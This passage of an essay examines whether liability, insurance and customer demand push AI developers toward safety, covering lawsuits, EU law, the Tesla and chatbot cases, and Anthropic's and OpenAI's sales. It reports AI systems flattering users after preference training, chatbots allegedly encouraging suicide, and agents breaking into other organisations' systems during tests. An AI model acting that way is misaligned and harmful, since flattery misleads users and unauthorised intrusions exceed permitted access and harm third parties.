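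Polinsky and Shavell support their view with studies of three products. Makers of small aircraft paid $24m for lawsuits and claims in 1976 and $210m in 1986, yet the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly than before. For cars, John Graham found that liability had no detectable effect on deaths between 1950 and 1988. Richard Manning found that lawsuits over the DPT vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 in 1985–87, while the vaccine stayed the same.

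Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that these studies can't support such a broad conclusion. They all examine a change from ordinary negligence law to stricter liability, so they don't show how safe products would be if victims couldn't sue at all. In terms of the table, the companies studied may already have borne a good share of the harm under older liability law, so a further increase would have had little effect.

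Lawsuits can also make customers and regulators more effective. General Motors recalled its ignition switch only after an engineer working for a victim's lawyer discovered the secret change to the part. Without that lawsuit, the regulator and car buyers might never have learned of it. Goldberg and Zipursky also cite interviews from 1983 in which executives of large firms said that liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, although they often couldn't tell what the courts wanted them to change.

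The two sides also disagree about what liability is for. Goldberg and Zipursky think people should be able to hold a company to account for wrongfully injuring them, whatever the effect on accident rates. They also think compensation matters more than Polinsky and Shavell allow. In one of their examples, a man whose brakes fail has $70,000 of losses that his insurance doesn't cover. He settles for $60,000, of which his lawyer takes $20,000 and his insurer $10,000. The remaining $30,000 leaves him $40,000 short but could still make a great difference to him.

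Liability deters a company through the amount it pays, regardless of how much the victim keeps. The company's own legal bills therefore deter it too, but poorly, because a careful company may also have to defend itself in court.

### What a verdict costs a carmaker

A lost lawsuit could cost a company much more than the damages if it frightened customers or encouraged other victims to sue. Garber and Adams (1998), in *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts*, looked for these effects after American verdicts between 1985 and 1996. For 61 verdicts against carmakers, they compared the next month's sales of the car model involved with a forecast based on the company's other sales. They also ran an event study of share prices, covering 64 verdicts against American carmakers and 116 in their favour.

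Sales were 1% to 2% below forecast, well within normal forecasting error. Over two days, share prices rose an average of 0.1% when the carmaker lost and fell 0.2% when it won, the opposite of what one would expect. Both changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

Most buyers probably never heard about the verdicts. The Wall Street Journal reported only five of the 64. Investors may also have expected an appeal, or known that companies tend to settle the cases they are most likely to lose.

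But the test could easily have missed a large loss. The average award was $13.4m in 1996 dollars, and share prices varied so much that the results would be consistent with an average loss of about $110m, eight times the award. The sales figures are also consistent with a fall of 8%. Garber and Adams point out that few of these verdicts affected large numbers of similar cases, as a verdict about a drug might. Their results are good evidence against a dramatic reaction to a typical car verdict, but they don't show that lawsuits as a whole cost little.

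Managers may also overreact to lawsuits. Garber and Adams suggest that executives remember a few famous awards and so think such losses are more likely than they are. If so, liability could deter a company more than its expected cost alone would. The company might respond by making a safer product, or by avoiding internal criticism that a lawyer could read out in court.

### Lawsuits and small aircraft

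In 1994, Congress barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft once an aircraft was 18 years old. Annual US sales of new small aircraft had fallen from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928, and manufacturers blamed lawsuits over decades-old aircraft.

Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the law to study aircraft owners and pilots. People who expect compensation for an accident have less reason to prevent it, a problem economists call moral hazard. It is usually hard to measure because a change in liability also affects the manufacturer's behaviour. But a manufacturer can't redesign an aircraft it built 18 years ago, so any sudden change when the aircraft reaches that age should come from the people flying it.

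In an earlier draft, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) followed a random sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They gave extra weight to aircraft that had had accidents, because accidents are rare, and corrected for this in the analysis. Once the manufacturer was no longer liable, owners flew less often and less at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. In the published version, the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

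This shows that liability can have a hidden downside, but it doesn't show that liability fails to make manufacturers careful. The study relies on the manufacturer's design being fixed, so it provides no evidence on whether companies designed their new aircraft less carefully after 1994. Part of the fall in accidents also came from people giving up flights they would have enjoyed.

Liability may also have made flying less safe by keeping old aircraft in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimate that rising liability costs cut sales of new small aircraft by 90%, and that the resulting ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to fly home-built aircraft, which crash more often. Lawsuits probably don't explain the whole fall in sales, since the early 1980s also brought a recession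 and very high interest rates. But it is plausible that liability costs reduce safety by discouraging people from buying new aircraft, and the same would apply to any product that is safer than the one it replaces.

### When liability encourages or prevents innovation

A company that has to pay for accidents has a reason to look for safer designs, but it may also avoid new products that could lead to lawsuits. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found both effects among American manufacturers. At average liability costs, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, for example from 2% to 2.3%. At very high liability costs, it reduced innovation.

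The increase came more from research on products than from research on how to make them, which fits the idea that companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. But inventive companies may sell new products that attract lawsuits, and not all product research improves safety.

When the risk of liability becomes too high, companies may leave a market, as some suppliers of medical implant materials did. In the 1980s, a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. Many of them failed, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Since Vitek couldn't pay, patients sued DuPont. DuPont won almost all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence, and it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

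Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's 2022 study *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* measured the effect by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by about 36% relative to the others. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers hardly changed, probably because implants had been a tiny part of their business. For the same reason, they had little to lose by abandoning the implant makers. In 1998, Congress protected suppliers from most such lawsuits if they had only sold the raw material and had met the buyer's specifications.

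Viscusi also thinks that courts may treat new risks more harshly than familiar ones. In his 2012 review *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, published by the Cato Institute, he warns that this could keep safer products off the market. Suppose a driving system prevents ten ordinary crashes for every crash of a new kind that it causes. The person injured in the new kind of crash can sue, even though the system saved ten others who don't know it saved them.

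### Why Congress limited lawsuits over vaccines and drugs

Vaccines carry a small risk for the person who takes them but benefit everyone else, because a vaccinated child is less likely to infect others. If lawsuits raise the price or drive manufacturers away, fewer children may be vaccinated, and even people who would never have bought the vaccine may fall ill as a result. By 1986, several companies had stopped making DPT vaccine. Lederle, which still made it, charged $11.40 a dose and attributed $8 of this to liability.

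That year, Congress created a compensation scheme that began paying claims in 1988. A vaccine tax funds it, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Families apply to a special court and don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time after vaccination, the court generally presumes that the vaccine caused it. Compensation for pain and suffering can't exceed $250,000. Families can reject the award and sue, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they can't sue over a vaccine's design.

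This weakens the manufacturer's incentive to be careful, because greater care doesn't lower the tax. Goldberg and Zipursky note that Congress acted partly because it thought manufacturers could do little to change their products in response to lawsuits. Biology and the FDA's rules left them few alternative designs.

Japan had a gentler whooping cough vaccine from 1981, but American infants didn't get it until 1996. The surge in lawsuits hadn't brought it to them sooner, and it was still introduced after lawsuits were limited. This fits Polinsky and Shavell's argument, though nobody can know whether continued lawsuits would have sped up its approval. However, the newer vaccine's protection fades faster than the older one's.

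Ordinary drugs have no such scheme. In 2009, the Supreme Court ruled that FDA approval of a drug's label doesn't generally protect the manufacturer from a claim that the warning was too weak, because the company can strengthen the warning itself and seek approval afterwards. In 2011, however, the court ruled that patients can't bring such claims against makers of generic drugs, the cheaper copies that fill about 90% of American prescriptions. Federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as the original, so its maker couldn't have added a warning.

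The limit on generic manufacturers' liability resulted from a conflict between two sets of rules, not from an effort to keep drugs affordable or safe. It means that two patients with the same injury can have different legal rights because a pharmacist gave one of them the generic. It also reduces the legal risk to a generic manufacturer that discovers a danger and keeps quiet, although the manufacturer must still report side effects to the FDA.

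### Europe extends liability to software

The European Union is moving in the opposite direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and is due to apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A company will be liable for harm from a defective product even if the victim can't show that the company was careless, and it can't use licence terms to avoid that liability.

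The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of personal data files. It removes an option that let countries cap a company's total liability at €70m or more. A product can be defective because the company failed to supply a security update. Victims will also find it easier to prove their case, because a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that the victim would otherwise have great difficulty proving one.

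But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business. It would therefore cover little of the loss from an outage like CrowdStrike's, which was mostly from cancelled flights and lost sales. It also exempts free and open-source software developed outside a business, though a company that builds such software into its product is liable for the result. Component makers can be liable too, so an AI developer that supplies a model to other companies could face the same kind of risk that DuPont faced with implants.

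The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, sets minimum security standards for software and connected devices. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must also design products securely and normally supply security updates for at least five years. Fines can reach €15m or 2.5% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher. A company that breaks these rules may also find it harder to defend itself in court, because the directive lets judges presume that a product is defective if it breaches a safety rule meant to prevent the harm suffered.

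### The Tesla verdict

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S ran through a junction in Florida and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had turned on Autopilot and was looking for a phone he had dropped. His foot was on the accelerator.

Tesla blamed the driver, arguing that pressing the accelerator had overridden the system's ability to brake. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads for which it wasn't designed. In August 2025, a federal jury put the victims' losses at $129m and found Tesla 33% responsible, making its share about $43m. The jury added $200m in punitive damages. In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla is appealing.

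Neither victim was Tesla's customer, so Polinsky and Shavell's argument would also support liability here. The $243m total is more than five times Tesla's share of the losses, but only about 3% of its 2024 profit. Tesla's shares fell 1.8% on the day of the verdict, when the market fell 1.6%. As with the verdicts Garber and Adams studied, the share price movement is almost no guide to what the case will cost.

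The verdict may cost Tesla more in other cases than in this one. The victims' lawyers say Tesla had turned down an offer to settle this case for $60m. A month after the verdict, it settled two California lawsuits over other Autopilot crashes.

Regulators had acted earlier. Under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to make Autopilot monitor drivers more closely. In February 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Tesla had stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its marketing there, after the department threatened a 30-day suspension of the company's licence to sell cars. Neither change required a jury verdict, though both addressed problems the victims' lawyers had raised.

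### Lawsuits over chatbots

An AI developer could argue that product liability doesn't apply to chatbots because they provide speech or a service. One of the first tests of this argument was Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, filed in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company's chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including the claim that the app's design was defective. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms, so the case ended without a verdict on who was responsible.

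In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI cut short its safety tests to release the model before a competitor's. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says he bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to suicides and delusions.

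Another lawsuit, filed in December 2025, concerns someone who wasn't using the product. The estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's paranoid beliefs about her before he killed her and himself. Her family could hardly have reduced OpenAI's profit by cancelling a subscription, so liability may be the only way for a harm like this to affect it.

Victims will often struggle to prove that a chatbot caused the harm. Suicide usually has several causes, and many chatbot users were already unwell, much as many Vioxx patients were already at risk of a heart attack. But the chatbot company may have a record of the whole conversation, whereas there is no such record of what a drug did to a particular patient. A California law that took effect in 2026 also stops companies from defending themselves by claiming that an AI system acted on its own.

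Both companies have changed their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025. The timing suggests the lawsuits mattered, but the companies also faced bad publicity and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. As Goldberg and Zipursky point out, these pressures reinforce each other, so it may be impossible to say how much each contributed.

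### What insurers will cover

Insurance can strengthen the incentive to make a product safe if the premium depends on how safe it is. An AI developer that could cut its premium by $5m a year with $3m of extra testing would do the testing. Setting premiums this way requires insurers to judge the risk, and many doubt that they can.

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use the exclusions. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms, to exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability cover.

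These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A shop whose chatbot gives dangerous advice may have to pay for the harm out of its own funds, so it has more reason to choose a safer system or to demand that the developer share the cost. If the shop is too small to pay, the victim bears the loss.

Other insurers have begun to sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and some Lloyd's of London insurers began covering losses from faulty chatbots in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits. The audits show the insurer how careful a company is, as Shavell's analysis requires. But AI insurers have very few claims to learn from, while car insurers can check their prices against millions of past accidents.

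A single fault can also harm many customers at once, because thousands of businesses may use the same model. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m at one company, but not 10,000 losses from the same failure.

The largest AI developers have little insurance compared with the claims they could face. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300m of cover for new AI risks, although another of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300m is only slightly more than a jury ordered Tesla to pay over one crash.

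## Does a reputation for safety bring AI developers customers?

Safety can help AI developers win customers as well as avoid lawsuits. Many businesses will pay for a model that does what they ask and keeps their data private. There is much weaker evidence that customers will pay extra to protect strangers or to make a rare catastrophe less likely.

### Which kinds of safety do customers want?

Suppose a law firm uses an AI model to review contracts. It loses money if the model invents a clause, ignores an instruction or reveals one client's documents to another, so it will pay more for a model that makes these mistakes less often. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger write a computer virus.

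The firm can also check the first kind of safety more easily. If a model gets 1% of contracts wrong, a test on 1,000 old contracts will reveal about ten mistakes. The same test would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million disaster, much as drug trials miss rare side effects.

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 to find out what they would pay for data protection. They chose between imaginary subscriptions with different prices and data rules. Zou estimated that, on average, they would pay $11.20 a month to stop people from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of AI training. Zou works at Profound, a company that helps brands track how AI assistants describe them, and her paper lists no outside funder.

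People's behaviour suggests they care less than this. More than 80% of the users were concerned about what happens to their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained its models on what they typed.

The feature that users valued most, keeping the developer's staff from reading their conversations, may conflict with other people's safety. A developer that suspects a user of planning an attack may want its staff to read that user's conversations. When customers pay to prevent this, other people are less protected.

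### How alignment made a model more useful

Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend, within agreed limits. Some alignment work directly improves the product. An early example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

Its predecessor, GPT-3, had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet, so it might respond to a question with a list of similar questions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings by giving each answer a score, r:

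chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Finally, OpenAI trained the main model to write answers that earned high scores.

People preferred the new model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, the new model added information that wasn't there 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests. This is an example of an alignment tax, the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system aligned. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the extra training, which took less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3.

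OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default for its business customers in January 2022 and trained ChatGPT with a similar method later that year. This suggests that alignment research can pay for itself.

But customers mostly gained a model that followed instructions better. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and avoiding harm. A model that follows instructions well is also more useful to someone who wants to hurt a third party. When users asked for abusive text, InstructGPT's output was more abusive than GPT-3's.

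### When users prefer the worse answer

A model trained on people's preferences will also learn their weaknesses. If 55% of people prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, the formula above gives the flattering answer a score 0.2 higher. Training can then push the model to flatter everyone, including the 45% who prefer honesty.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how people respond to this kind of flattery. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had told one version to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and the other to treat it as wrong. People who talked to the flattering version were afterwards more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. But they rated its answers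 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and put their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

The experiment may exaggerate the commercial value of flattery, because the other version always took the opposing side. People might like balanced advice just as much. The experiment also measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, and they may tire of flattery after six months.

Even so, the result weakens the case that customers will choose the safer model. Akerlof's car buyers knew that they might be buying a lemon, so they offered less. People in this experiment called the flattering model objective or fair about as often as they did the other one, so they couldn't discount it for a flaw they mistook for good advice. Switching developers wouldn't have helped them much either. The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*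 (2026), reports that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users too much. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had started using customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

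Public ridicule made the company act quickly, so concern for its reputation did constrain it to some extent. But this flattery was obvious enough for people to share screenshots of it, and a milder version would probably have kept its good ratings and its users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many people missed the older model's warmth that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

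### Why do businesses buy from Anthropic?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best example for people who think a reputation for safety attracts customers. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 because of concerns about safety, and it has presented itself as the more careful company ever since. In October 2026 it published a prospectus, the document required before a company sells shares to the public. Citing the prospectus, Financial Express (2026) reports that revenue rose from $386m in 2024 to $4.59bn in 2025, and then to $16.29bn in the first half of 2026. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier.

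Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that this success follows from the company's work on safety, because businesses want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Mint (2025) also argues that safety sells well, and that it may have helped Anthropic indirectly too. The company decided early on not to build entertainment products because people might become addicted to them, and concentrated instead on tools for work, which turned out to be a very good market. If that's right, Anthropic made money from its principles even if its customers didn't share them.

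Customers also had many other reasons to choose Claude, and the most important is probably that it writes good code. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks but only 7% of users overall. Anthropic has the same reputation for safety whatever people use Claude for, so that reputation can't easily explain such a large difference. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* attributes much of the company's growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers.

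Anthropic also made Claude easy to buy. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google sell it through their online marketplaces, so a business can add it to a bill it already pays. Sales through these marketplaces made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. For most of that time, Amazon sold Claude but not OpenAI's leading models. But some of these customers would otherwise have bought Claude directly, so the figures don't show how many sales Anthropic owes to the cloud companies.

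Low prices are less likely to explain why customers choose Anthropic. In August 2025, Anthropic charged $15 for a million tokens (fragments of words) written by Claude Sonnet 4, while OpenAI charged $10 for the same amount from GPT-5. Customers may pay 50% more because they trust Anthropic, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts, or just because they prefer the code Claude writes.

Most customers who stay with Anthropic spend far more over time. According to The Indian Express (2026), a group of customers that had spent $100 a year earlier was spending about $900 by September 2026, so some of the 11,900 large customers were probably small customers a year before. A reputation for safety may help persuade a business to try Claude, but a ninefold increase in spending suggests the business found it useful.

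### What buyers say about safety

Surveys could help separate these explanations, but they rarely cover safety on its own. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 600 people who make technology decisions at American companies for *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. Among companies that had switched AI models, 46% gave "security and safety" as a reason, 44% gave price and 42% gave performance. Anthropic's supporters could reasonably cite this, although Menlo gains if people believe it. The bigger problem is that the category combines protecting the customer's own data with protecting everyone else. In a smaller Menlo survey in 2025, performance was the main reason for switching.

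Consumers who trust AI are more likely to pay for it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked about 2,400 people what they would pay for AI services that act on their behalf. Each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of willingness to pay a monthly fee by 1.52. If half of one group would pay, about 60% of a group one point more trusting would. But among those willing to pay something, people with more trust didn't offer clearly more. In this survey, trust seems to bring in customers without letting the developer charge each of them more. The survey also measured trust in AI generally, which one developer's good conduct may raise for its competitors too.

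In Zou's survey of trust in AI developers, 59% of users who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT put Claude higher. Among Claude's own users, 76% placed it in their top three for trust.

Among people who had heard of each product but didn't use it, 41% put Claude in their top three, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Google's Gemini. If a reputation for safety were drawing consumers to Claude, that reputation should show up among people who haven't tried it yet. Zou's explanation is that people come to trust Claude by using it, although those who already trusted it may also have been more likely to start. High trust doesn't necessarily mean that a product is safe, since people in the flattery experiment trusted the more flattering model.

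A better survey could use Zou's method to offer business buyers two models with the same price, accuracy and data protection that differ only in their chance of harming outsiders. Buyers might still say they would pay more for safety than they actually would if a cheaper supplier were available.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic lost the US Defense Department as a customer because it wouldn't give up two limits on what the department could do to other people with Claude. The department had used Claude since March 2025, and that September it asked to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

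In February, the department threatened to cancel a $200m contract and blacklist Anthropic, as Eadicicco and Goldman reported for CNN in *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about*. The company refused to back down, and President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products. In March, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. OpenAI had already reached its own agreement with the department.

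Many consumers took Anthropic's side. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps at the end of February, and the company reported record daily sign-ups. This is roughly what Klein and Leffler's theory would predict, since giving up $200m is more convincing than a much cheaper advertisement. But some of the new users may have been protesting against Trump or OpenAI. Anthropic had also advertised during the Super Bowl that month, promising to keep adverts out of Claude.

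Replacing $200m would take about 830,000 people paying $20 a month for a year, and sign-ups don't show how many people paid or stayed. The surge didn't bring Claude close to ChatGPT, which 58% of users in Zou's survey that June still mainly relied on.

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the $200m contract, which was equal to about 0.6% of its $33.24bn revenue for the first nine months of 2026 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. The dispute may still have cost it some sales. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the conflict could lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). A company that depended on government work, or was growing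 slowly, would have found it much harder to refuse.

Anthropic has had mixed results in court because the department used two different laws against it. On August 27, a federal judge in California struck down one designation and ruled that the government had violated the company's right to free speech. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the government opposed that request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

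The appeals court's reasoning helps explain why a customer may not want this kind of safety. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority thought the department could reasonably worry that limits Anthropic had trained into Claude would make a critical defence system "fail to engage". On this reasoning, restrictions that might protect other people made the product less reliable for the customer.

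In the week of the Pentagon's ultimatum, Anthropic loosened its safety policy, saying that rivals who cared less about safety would otherwise get ahead. Its sales don't seem to have suffered. Perhaps few customers noticed the change during such a public fight over the contract, or perhaps customers care more about how Claude behaves at work than about the company's plans for preventing a catastrophe.

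### OpenAI's revenue after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. If customers avoid developers that have safety failures, OpenAI's sales should have suffered in the third quarter. They grew faster instead:

| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI's revenue | Growth | Anthropic's revenue | Growth |
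|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $5.7bn | | $4.8bn | |
| April–June | $6.7bn | 18% | $11.5bn | Over 140% |
| July–September | $10.0bn | About 50% | $17.0bn | 47% |

Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) gives both second-quarter figures. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives OpenAI's third-quarter figure, and Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering* gives OpenAI's 18% growth in the second quarter. The first-quarter figures are estimates calculated from the later ones.

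OpenAI hasn't published these numbers, and Bloomberg's source was an unnamed person who knew what the company had told investors. The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales through cloud companies, which it pays about 16% of each dollar, while OpenAI leaves out sales through partners such as Amazon. This difference affects the totals more than the growth rates. In September, news reports put OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at nearly $70bn, but Reuters later reported that it was almost $50bn and that the higher number came mainly from an attempt to match Anthropic's method.

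There were other reasons for OpenAI's growth. The company released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, and told investors that its growth sped up afterwards, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). It also cut prices to win customers from Anthropic, as Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

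Astra can't explain all of the growth, because it was on sale for only about four weeks of the quarter. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $27bn a year, and by August its run rate was above $40bn, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026). So sales were probably rising quickly in the weeks after the intrusion, before the new model arrived. The number of paying ChatGPT customers also rose slightly, to about 100 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

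The intrusion could still have cost OpenAI a lot of money, because these figures rule out a mass departure of customers but not a smaller loss. If revenue would otherwise have grown by 60%, OpenAI lost about $700m in the quarter.

Customers who wanted to leave also had no obviously safer alternative. Anthropic disclosed that summer that its own models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the quarter when OpenAI's sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this to disappointing Claude models, customers' objections to how long Anthropic kept their data, and the strength of Astra. These are one commentator's judgments, but they suggest customers were comparing the products more than the companies' safety records.

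The intrusion harmed Hugging Face but did little or no direct harm to OpenAI's customers, who might react very differently if an agent damaged their own business. Ravi Mhatre, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, predicted in Mint's 2025 article that the company would benefit from its focus on safety when models misbehaved. Some models did misbehave in July 2026, but customers mostly stayed with the developers they were already using.

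## What does safety cost AI developers in sales and time?

Customers mostly stayed with OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but they may be quicker to leave a developer whose models fall behind. Caution therefore probably hurts an AI developer most by delaying its releases, because a rival can release something better in the meantime.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. It also warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Companies list almost every plausible risk in a prospectus, partly because shareholders can sue over one they left out, so these warnings don't show how much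 time or revenue Anthropic is likely to lose.

Some safety measures can also drive customers away directly. One is storing their conversations so that staff can investigate misuse. Mowshowitz points to a passage in the prospectus about data-retention problems with Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter partly for other reasons, so the slowdown can't be used to measure how many customers left over data retention.

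### A rough price for a six-week delay

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. That figure allows a rough estimate of what a delay costs:

lost revenue = weekly revenue × weeks of delay × share of revenue from new models × fraction of that share lost.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96bn works out at about $1.3bn a week. Six weeks of that is $7.8bn, and 80% of it is about $6.3bn. Anthropic would lose the whole $6.3bn only if customers bought nothing while they waited for the new model. Most would keep using the previous one, so the result depends mainly on the last term in the formula, which is a guess:

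| Fraction of new-model revenue lost during the delay | Cost of six weeks |
|---|---|
| 5% | $0.3bn |
| 10% | $0.6bn |
| 25% | $1.6bn |
| 50% | $3.1bn |
| 100% | $6.3bn |

A second estimate uses Anthropic's growth. Its annualized revenue reached $81bn at the end of October, $10bn more than a month earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. If a delay put off all growth by six weeks, annualized revenue would be about $14bn lower. Anthropic would lose about $1.2bn in sales each month until it caught up, or $3.5bn over three months. This estimate is probably too high, because some growth comes from customers finding more uses for models they already have.

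A cost of $0.6bn to $3.5bn therefore seems plausible, or about 4% to 20% of one quarter's revenue. Most of it would come out of profit, because a delay wouldn't reduce Anthropic's bills much. The company has to pay $69.8bn over 12 months under existing commitments, mainly for computing, according to The Tech Portal. But if the delay comes at the start of training, the company might make up some of the time in the months before launch.

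A delay also sets a developer back further when the whole field is moving faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, six weeks of delay postpones as much progress as 12 weeks would have the year before. METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, so the equivalent delay could be about 8 to 18 weeks.

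### What the developers held back in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training or releases several times during the year:

| Date | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Training that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks |
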